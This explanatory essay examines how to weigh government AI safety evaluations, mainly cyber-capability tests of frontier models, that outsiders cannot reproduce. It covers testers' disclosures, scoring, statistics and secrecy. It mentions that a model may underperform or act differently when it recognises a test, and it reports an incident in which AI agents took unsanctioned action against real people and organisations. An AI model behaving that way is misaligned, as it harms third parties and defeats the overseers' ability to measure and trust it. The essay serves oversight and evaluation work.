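# Weighing government AI safety findings that cannot be independently reproduced

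## What governments test in secret, and why

Governments test advanced AI models to learn whether the models could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. They publish some of what they find and withhold the rest. A confidential finding is a conclusion that an official states or acts on while withholding the material others would need to repeat the test.

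Governments test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks.

In July 2026, for example, British and American testers jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The other test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. This one has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, or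 roughly 20 hours' work for a human expert. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The range has no active defenders and contains a deliberate way in, so the testers concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had initial access.

The British half of that team was AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The American half was CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and was renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred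 term for AI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget.

Since June 2026 a third tester, the National Security Agency (NSA), has mattered more for secret work than either of the other two. The NSA is the American agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps to defend the government's most sensitive networks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the civilian centre's remit as leading "unclassified evaluations", with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

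### What it would take to check a test

Reproduction means independently repeating a test with the same materials and method to see whether the result recurs. Part of the Kimi K3 evaluation allows this. ExploitBench is public, and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, within days of the assessment. Anyone with enough computing power could then try to obtain the same score. The American models' scores are harder to reproduce because the testers switched off system-level safeguards that are on in the commercial versions. An outsider who repeats the test on a commercial version may meet refusals and record a lower score, even if neither party made a mistake.

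Replication with new materials tests the same claim in a different way. A second laboratory might build its own simulated network and have Kimi K3 attack it. A similar result would suggest that the first one reflected a general skill rather than a quirk of one network. A worse result would be hard to interpret, because the new network might be harder to attack.

In a reanalysis, someone reworks the original data without rerunning the test. With the logs of Kimi K3's ten attempts, an analyst could recount the steps and check the average of 17. That would expose a scoring error, but any flaws in the design of the range would still affect the result. In an audit, auditors check whether the testers followed their own protocol, whether the reported number matches the logs, and who could have changed the text before release. They can pass a badly designed test if the testers documented it well.

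By definition, outsiders cannot reproduce a confidential finding. They can sometimes try to replicate it if the model is commercially available, and a government can give selected people access to reanalyse or audit the finding.

### Three kinds of secrecy

Classification is a legal status. An authorized official marks information as secret on national security grounds, and then only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. A developer or scientist cannot waive this restriction, even when the information is about the developer's own product.

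Commercial confidentiality rests on an agreement between a government and a company, and the company can usually waive it. NIST's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The administration did not disclose their details, according to the newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

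The third kind is a decision not to publish, which requires neither classification nor a contract and which an agency can reverse at any time. In July 2025, for example, CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry, released safety evaluations of 15 models from three Chinese companies and rated two of the models high-risk. As ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out, CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported, so the public could see how risk varied across the models but, in most cases, not which model each result belonged to.

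A finding can be secret for all three reasons at once, so it helps to identify which ones apply. A company's consent allows release only if confidentiality was the sole obstacle. If an agency withholds a report only because it prefers to, national security law doesn't justify refusing a request for it.

### The usual reasons

The most intuitive reason for secrecy is that the details of a finding can be dangerous. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders, because the model could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that the defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Publishing those flaws before the software's owners had repaired them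 would have helped attackers exploit them. This argument for secrecy is strong while a flaw remains unrepaired, but it weakens as repairs are released.

A second reason for secrecy is to keep test questions and answers out of the text that models learn from, much of which comes from the internet. If test material circulates there, a later model may score well from memory, and testers can no longer tell skill from recall or make meaningful comparisons with earlier models. When CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it used nine public benchmarks and PortBench, an internal test in which a model moves command-line tools from one programming language to another. This task is not hazardous, but keeping the test private prevents developers from training on it. It also means that outsiders can rerun only the nine public benchmarks.

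The third reason is to protect developers' trade secrets. By May 2026, CAISI had evaluated unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers could also measure capabilities the safeguards would block. A public score for an unreleased model would show competitors how far its developer had got. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that early government access under the new American arrangements of June 2026 raises significant concerns about intellectual property and competition. The Congressional Research Service adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

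Governments also withhold results to protect intelligence sources and methods, and the NSA's new benchmark appears to be an example. Testing whether a model can carry out advanced intrusions requires realistic examples of them. An intelligence agency's best examples probably come from its own operations or from watching someone else's. If the NSA published the tasks, a foreign intelligence service could work out which techniques the Americans have, or which of its own they have noticed. This explanation is an inference from the choice of agency, since the executive order that created the benchmark gives no reason for classifying it.

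None of these reasons clearly justifies withholding a bare score for a model that is already on sale, because such a score reveals no exploit, test question, launch plan or tradecraft. Officials could reply that the score helps attackers choose a model. That is true, but attackers can also find out which model to pick by trying them.

### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register published it three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 covers model testing.

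Section 3(a) directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build, within 60 days, "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". Section 3 does not mention biological or chemical risks, which CAISI also tests for, so the order alone gives no ground for classifying a result about them.

The same process sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The wording leaves unclear whether the "determination" is the threshold itself, the verdict on a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads it as both, and objects that one official then sets the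 standard and judges models against it, with no outside party able to catch an error. The order does not publicly define "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray concluded that developers may therefore not know beforehand whether their model crosses the threshold, and that the criteria will not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards.

The order directs the agencies to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This wording sets no deadline and does not mention the public or Congress. In a letter his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, read it as letting the NSA director decide when sharing is appropriate. The text does not quite support that reading, because sharing is listed among the agencies' joint duties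 and the director's special power concerns the determination. On either reading, researchers outside government have no right to see the assessments.

Section 3(b) creates a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. That release may come well before the public launch, although press accounts often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, so a covered model's test results can be commercially confidential as well as classified. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a designation gives the government no power under this order to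 block a release.

The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

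### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The order itself does not mention CAISI, and nothing in it forbids the centre to publish. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, and CAISI would continue to evaluate models internally.

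The Journal reported that the reason was security, citing growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The White House's on-the-record reply, as quoted by Gizmodo, praised a "whole-of-government effort" but did not give this explanation. The Journal's sources also described a dispute over responsibilities, in which some officials believed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Both may have been motives. The concern about biological weapons fits awkwardly with the order, whose classified process does not cover biology.

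Accounts differ on how much CAISI had published before the White House stepped in. The news site The Standing reported in *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) that CAISI had a public record of more than forty evaluations. NIST itself said in May that CAISI had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", a count that included assessments after release and other research as well as tests before release. NIST's running list of the centre's news shows only about half a dozen assessments of models, three of them later than the May statement. The list may have gaps, but on this evidence most of the forty had not been published when the White House intervened.

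CAISI continued to publish after June. On 17 July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the full report has appendices on the benchmarks and the test set-up (CAISI, 2026). The Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later, and Fasano and colleagues record that an assessment of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, came out on 17 September. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. NIST's list shows no assessment since June devoted to an American model, but the listed assessments from before June also concern Chinese models and use American ones only for comparison. This makes it hard to tell what the instruction changed in practice. It may have stopped reports on American models that were in preparation, or it may have covered every model until someone relaxed it for foreign ones.

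AISI, meanwhile, kept publishing findings, including some that named American models. In July 2026 it identified Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as two models behind some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed. A published result can still be impossible to reproduce. The Kimi K3 assessment that AISI wrote with CAISI is public but relies partly on private benchmarks and on versions of American models that the public cannot use.

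## How a test becomes a public claim, and what is lost on the way

In April 2026 AISI announced that Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network without human help. For that test, the testers used one version of the model, with certain safeguards on or off. They chose the tasks, set the model's budget, scored its attempts and summarized the scores in a few numbers. Someone then compares such numbers with a risk threshold, and the public reads a headline. Errors can enter at any of these steps, and outsiders often cannot detect them without the model, the tasks or the logs.

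AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second test, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range with 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

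### The model under test

Developers often keep training a model under the same name, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. After publishing its April post, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the older checkpoint had failed to complete, in 3 of 10.

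The two checkpoints confused the public debate. Some sceptics argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), this claim had some basis for the early checkpoint, but the later one was much stronger. The labels are also confusing. Epoch AI calls the stronger checkpoint the "April" version because Anthropic gave it to partners on 7 April, but AISI's April post covers the weaker one. An outsider who has only the model's name cannot tell which checkpoint produced a score.

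AISI did not state in the April post which safeguards were active. It was clearer in December, when it said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. A test without safeguards therefore reveals little about what the public could get out of the model. Testers may also fail to remove the safeguards completely, and the score does not distinguish a refusal from an inability to do the task.

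### Tasks, effort and scoring

A model can do well on a task because the answer was in its training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the public test of browser flaws, but 39% on a version that used only flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Public write-ups of the older flaws may have helped it, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Anyone with access to the model can investigate such a gap on a public benchmark, but only AISI can check its private tasks for leaked answers.

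Tasks can also measure something other than what their names suggest. AISI explained that the first Mythos checkpoint failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range. The failure is therefore little evidence of how well the model can attack industrial equipment, though a reader who learned only the result might conclude that it was bad at this.

Elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, has a large effect on scores. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for each attempt at The Last Ones. Performance was still rising at that limit, so "3 of 10" describes the model at that budget. On AISI's set of shorter tasks, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest. It did so on the sixth only after AISI lifted the cap.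 AISI disclosed this. If it had published only the capped score, outsiders could not have known whether the model lacked the skill or ran out of tokens. A poor prompt or badly chosen tools would have been just as hard to detect.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. It might perform below its ability, or it might attack more freely because it infers that there is no real victim. An investigator cannot tell from the number of completed steps which of these happened, if either did. They would need the logs, and probably the chance to rerun the test in a more realistic setting. Even the logs might not be conclusive, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

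Readers also need a baseline to interpret a score. One baseline is an older model, Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps. The human baseline for The Last Ones, 20 hours, is weaker because it is AISI's estimate. For its shorter tasks, AISI timed human experts on just over a third and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six of those tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the token cap, so these tasks cannot show how much more it can do.

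Scoring faults are easiest to find when the test material is public. Epoch AI examined CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model reads a description of a past vulnerability and tries to crash the program with it. About 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw. The instructions also didn't make clear that only the described flaw counted, so a model could crash the program through a different flaw and get no credit. Epoch AI could find these problems because it could read the tasks, but nobody outside AISI and its collaborators can inspect the scoring of The Last Ones in the same way.

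A score also omits whatever the scoring rule does not count. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, which a success rate would not have shown.

### What ten attempts can establish

The choice of summary statistic can make the same performance look modest or complete. OpenAI scores its internal cyber ranges by whether a model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would have about a 99.7% chance of passing such a test (1 − 0.7^16). One tester could accurately report a 30% success rate while another accurately reports that the model solved the range.

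The average of 22 steps adds some information to the "3 of 10" result. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18 of 32 and typically got past the halfway point. But a model that gets stuck at step 18 cannot attempt step 19, so the sample is ten attempts, not 320 separate trials.

Scores for the same model also change between reports. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises a later AISI evaluation in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on expert tasks, rather than the 73% reported earlier, and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. A reader who compared GPT-5.5's new score with Mythos Preview's old one would reverse AISI's ranking. GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones also changed, from 2 of 10 in that evaluation to 3 of 10 in AISI's later post. AISI may have changed the tasks, repeated the runs or tested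 another checkpoint, but outsiders cannot tell which from the scores.

Because AISI published the number of attempts, readers can work out how much chance might have affected the results. A common method is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of true success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. For an observed rate p in n attempts, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

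For 3 of 10, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 of 10, it runs from about 31% to 83%. Any true rate between 31% and 60% is compatible with both results. Overlap alone does not rule out a difference, so it is useful to compare the results directly with Fisher's exact test. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. These twenty runs therefore do not establish that the newer checkpoint was better. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed roughly 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, so this would require a lot of computing.

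AISI's other evidence makes an improvement more likely. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and Epoch AI reports 0 of 10 for every other model. If that includes the older checkpoint, a combined test of both ranges lowers the 37% to about 7%. Epoch AI also combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found the stronger checkpoint about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The index is only partly independent evidence because it includes AISI's tests, and Epoch AI had to read many of those scores off published charts. Epoch AI left out the Cooling Tower result because AISI had not published the average number of steps. The newer checkpoint was probably better, but the runs on The Last Ones give only a rough idea of how much.

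### From a score to a danger

AISI concluded from the April results that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, the same narrow conclusion that it and CAISI later reached about Kimi K3. The ranges had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often use. The tests also did not penalize actions that would set off security alerts, so a noisy attack could score as well as a stealthy one. AISI said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. These caveats are easily lost when a headline reports that an AI can take over a corporate network.

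AISI's December report on two newer models shows the comparison with a risk threshold more clearly. Under one part of its definition, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported that rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, a conclusion that depends heavily on what counts as a hardened target.

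AISI had built a new range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences than The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether models could find and exploit a way through a company network where nobody had deliberately planted one. The models started with no login credentials and had to gain control of the network's research section by recovering a scrambled copy of its administrator's password.

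*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways the network was easier to attack than a real one might be. It had automated protection on individual machines, but no security team to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network had no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now use. But some of these differences could make an attack harder, since a small network with no users offers fewer mistakes to exploit.

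Another evaluator reached a more cautious result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The two evaluators may have set different standards for "hardened", and someone would need to examine both test environments to find out.

### The setup error in Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in 12 of 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Because AISI disclosed the interrupted run, readers can check whether leaving it out matters. The lower end of the Wilson interval is about 74% for 11 of 11, and about 65% if the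 interrupted run counts as a failure. Even 65% is far above anything the April runs could establish for Mythos Preview on an easier range.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) bases its headline on the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The article also reports the median, which was 15.4 hours and $168. Both figures are accurate, but the median is a better guide to what a typical attempt would take.

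AISI also disclosed that it had misconfigured the range's router, which let the models disguise their connections as traffic from inside the network. The models could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI said the models had in effect started from "assumed compromise", as though an attacker already had a foothold.

The disclosure lets readers correct for the error. The error made the range easier, so the results are weak evidence that the models could have broken in from outside, but they are still good evidence that the models could get from a foothold to control of the network. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also holds if that model had the same head start, because it still failed. If AISI had not disclosed the error, readers would have credited the Astra models with a complete break-in and had no particular reason to doubt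 it. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range, which should show how much the error mattered.

The admission is also mildly reassuring about the testers. They evidently checked how the models got in as well as whether they succeeded, and they published a detail that weakened their own result. They may still have missed other mistakes.

Readers without the logs cannot check whether all 23 successful runs depended on the router error, or whether the models also exploited another weakness that AISI missed. They must also accept AISI's judgement that the models did "original and experimental security research". An outside specialist might agree, or might see a competent adaptation of known techniques. Readers also cannot judge how good the defences were. The builders planted no route, but they may have left an easy one by accident. The security company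 SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design, but either they missed the router error or it arose later.

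## How much an uncheckable finding should change a reader's mind

A reader who cannot repeat a government's test can still treat the result as testimony. The evidence is then that an agency made a statement, and its strength depends on how much more likely the agency was to make the statement if it is true than if it is false. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical article on how laypeople can judge specialists, imagines someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes while a person nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener can reasonably believe the descriptions until looking up and seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. This undermines the testimony even though the listener has learned nothing new about the cars. Similarly, a reader without the logs of a secret test may still be able to find out whether the testers had proper access to the model, what they stood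 to gain, and whether their earlier statements held up.

### A worked example

Suppose that, before hearing of any test, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. This is the reader's prior probability. The prior odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, here 0.20/0.80, or 0.25.

An agency then tests the model. If the model has the capability, the test detects it 90% of the time. If it doesn't, the test gives a false alarm 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, so for a positive result it is 0.90/0.10, or 9. Bayes' rule gives the posterior odds, which are the odds after the evidence has come in:

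posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 0.25 × 9 = 2.25

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. Here 2.25/3.25 is about 69%.

If 200 of 1,000 models have a capability and a test for it is right 90% of the time, the test will be positive for 180 of the models that have the capability and 80 of the 800 that don't. A positive result should therefore raise a reader's belief that a model has the capability from 20% to 69%, since 180 of the 260 positive results are correct. This is lower than the 90% some people expect because of the 80 false positives. A negative result would cut the reader's belief to about 3%.

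These inputs are illustrative. Nobody outside government knows the error rates of a classified benchmark, and the testers may not know them either.

### Claims the agency would have made anyway

The figure of 69% assumes that the agency always reports exactly what the test showed. Suppose instead there is a 15% chance that it would announce a danger whatever the result. Officials might already have decided to restrict the model and want support for the decision, or someone might have garbled the summary on its way to the press office. The probability of an announcement is then:

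- if the model has the capability: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.915
- if it does not: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.235

The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 3.9, so the reader's belief rises only to 49%. The ratio falls because the change more than doubles the rate of false announcements but barely affects how often the agency announces a real danger.

Ioannidis used this kind of model for medical research in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), and his *Correction* (2022) gives the formula in the form used here. Ioannidis (2007) pointed out in a reply to critics that bias limits how far even a perfect test can raise belief. If R is the prior odds and u is the chance that a finding is claimed whatever the test shows, the limit is 1 − u/(R + u), which is 62.5% when R is 0.25 and u is 0.15.

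Suppose an independent check, such as an auditor comparing the announcement with the test logs, cuts the 15% chance to 3%. The probabilities of an announcement become 0.903 and 0.127, and the reader's belief reaches 64%, slightly higher than the 62.5% that a perfect test could achieve without the check. In this example, an outsider learns more from a fairly good test that is honestly reported than from a perfect test whose reporting is in doubt.

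An agency's reluctance to announce a danger makes its claim more credible only if it leads the agency to check unwelcome results harder, or makes it less likely to announce something without good evidence. Suppose a test comes back positive with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not. If a reluctant agency publishes half its positive results, chosen without regard to whether they are correct, the probabilities of an announcement fall to 0.45 and 0.05. Their ratio is still 9, so the announcement is no stronger evidence of danger than if the agency had published every positive result.

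### One positive test out of how many?

An agency can also mislead by reporting a true result and leaving out the others. Suppose it ran five tests, each with the error rates above, and reports only that one came back positive. If the model is dangerous, at least one positive is almost certain (1 − 0.1^5, or 0.99999). If the model is harmless, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41. The likelihood ratio is about 2.4, so the reader's belief that the model is dangerous should rise only to 38%.

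This calculation applies when the reader knows only that five tests were run and at least one was positive. Knowing the exact number of positives would change the result, because with these error rates each positive multiplies the odds by 9 and each negative divides them by 9. One positive and four negatives would cut the reader's belief to about 0.03%, while three positives and two negatives would bring it back to 69%.

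Both calculations assume that the tests fail independently, which is often unrealistic. Five negatives could all result from the same poor elicitation, for example. A reader should not take the 0.03% literally, though four undisclosed negatives would still matter a great deal.

*Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently. A single positive result deserves less trust when many teams have looked for the effect, but replication can restore that trust. In the paper's worked example, positive results from two independent tests, with no other tests left unreported, raise the probability that the effect is real from 20% to 95%.

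### Two agencies, one source

A second agency's agreement may or may not work like a second test. For example, on 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. The agencies did not say which algorithms were affected.

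The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

Goldman shows that a second source's agreement with the first adds evidence for a claim only if the second source is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman calls a source that is equally likely to agree in both cases a "non-discriminating reflector", and its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. Such a source might agree with the first only 80% of the time, or 40%, and still add nothing, as long as the rate is the same whether the claim is true or false.

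In the worked example, belief stays at 69% if a second agency only passes on the first one's report. Suppose instead that the second agency examines the evidence, and would endorse a correct finding 95% of the time and a mistaken one 60% of the time. Its endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and raises belief to 78%. A fully independent test would raise it to 95%.

The British confirmation probably falls in between. Goldman says a second source can contribute by checking the first one's reasons for faults, even if it does no experiment of its own. Whitehouse's word "valid" may mean that British mathematicians checked the attack in this way, or it may mean that the centre trusts the NSA. He referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

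Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) supplied better evidence on 5 December, when they said their researchers had "separately" found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Separate discovery is the kind of independence that matters, although they did not say whether both companies had found the same weakness. They also said they were bringing forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. AI companies benefit from making their models sound powerful, but they would be less likely to pay for a hurried migration if they doubted the discovery.

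Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the American guidance on the day it came out. Counting their signatures would exaggerate the evidence for the secret discovery, because they endorsed advice to adopt the new standards, which a company might support without knowing anything about the discovery.

### What silence shows

Under some conditions, readers can infer a great deal from what a source doesn't disclose. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that someone who has verifiable information and cannot lie about it may end up having to reveal it. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model's low lifetime cost, which makes a sensible customer wonder what he has left out.

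Suppose an agency wants the public to think its evidence of a danger is strong. The true strength of the evidence is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30 or 40 points. If readers assumed that a silent agency had average evidence, 25 points, an agency with 30 or 40 would publish. Readers would then assume that a silent agency had 10 or 20, an average of 15, so an agency with 20 would publish too. Only an agency with 10 would stay silent, and readers could infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unraveling.

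Unraveling requires that readers know the agency has a result and can verify what it publishes, and that the agency can publish freely and without harm to itself. If publishing does the agency harm equivalent to 8 points, perhaps by exposing an intelligence source, unraveling stops early. An agency with 20 points would gain only 5 by separating itself from one with 10, so both stay silent. If the law forbids publication, agencies with 10 and 40 points both stay silent, and readers learn nothing about the evidence from their silence.

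In the worked example, if an agency certainly tested the model and announces every positive result, silence means the result was negative, and belief drops from 20% to about 3%. If the agency announces only half its positives, belief drops to about 13%. If it cannot announce anything, belief stays at 20%. So the lack of published results from the NSA's classified benchmark is no reason to think that American models have passed it. AISI regularly publishes findings about named models, so its silence about a model it is known to have tested would be slightly more informative, though it too may have security reasons for saying nothing.

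The silence of outside experts can be just as uninformative. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observed that academic cryptographers had said little about the secret discoveries. As he understood it, those who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing further access if they spoke, so their silence was no sign that they doubted the government. He also warned against reading too much into NIST's 3 December statement of confidence in the new post-quantum standards, which appeared to concern lattice research that Anthropic had already published rather than the private disclosures.

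Readers can sometimes learn more from what an agency leaves out of a document it publishes. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was at first surprised by the NSA's advice, because the newer algorithms have been studied less and might be more vulnerable to AI. The accompanying guidance told operators to check for algorithms missing from two approved lists. Its examples included elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption, "other than P-384 or P-521". That includes P-256, which is widely used on the internet. From this guidance, Schneier inferred that someone had weakened elliptic-curve systems, though almost certainly not enough to expose systems in use.

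This inference is reasonable, but the guidance may be only modest evidence for it. The guidance presents these algorithms as ones the approved lists already leave out, so the NSA might have chosen the same examples without any new discovery. Schneier later heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was "broken" in the cryptographers' sense, meaning weaker than expected. He noted that this matched hunches people already had. The tip is strong evidence if the source had seen the discovery, but adds little if the source had drawn the same conclusion from the same guidance.

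### Judging the source

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests, and their track records. Readers can use the same kinds of evidence to judge confidential findings, but secrecy weakens some more than others.

Secrecy weakens arguments the most as a guide to which expert to trust. A layperson often can't judge a technical argument directly, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't. Goldman treats this as an indirect sign of expertise, and warns that a polished speaker can fake it. An agency that holds classified evidence may be unable to answer an objection even when it has a good answer, so its failure to reply is weak evidence that it is wrong. Agreement among experts is useful only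 to the extent that they are independent. Credentials can show that the testers know their field, but not that the announcement matches what they found. An auditor's attestation would be more direct evidence of that match.

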